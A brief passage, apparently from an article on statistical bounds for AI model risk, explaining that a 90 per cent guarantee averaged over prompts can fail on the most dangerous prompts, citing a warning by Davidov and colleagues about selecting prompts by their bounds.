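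However, the 90 per cent is an average over prompts, so the bound could hold for every ordinary prompt and fail for all of the most dangerous 10 per cent. Davidov and colleagues warn that a user who selects prompts with especially high or low bounds can't assume that 90 per cent of those bounds hold.
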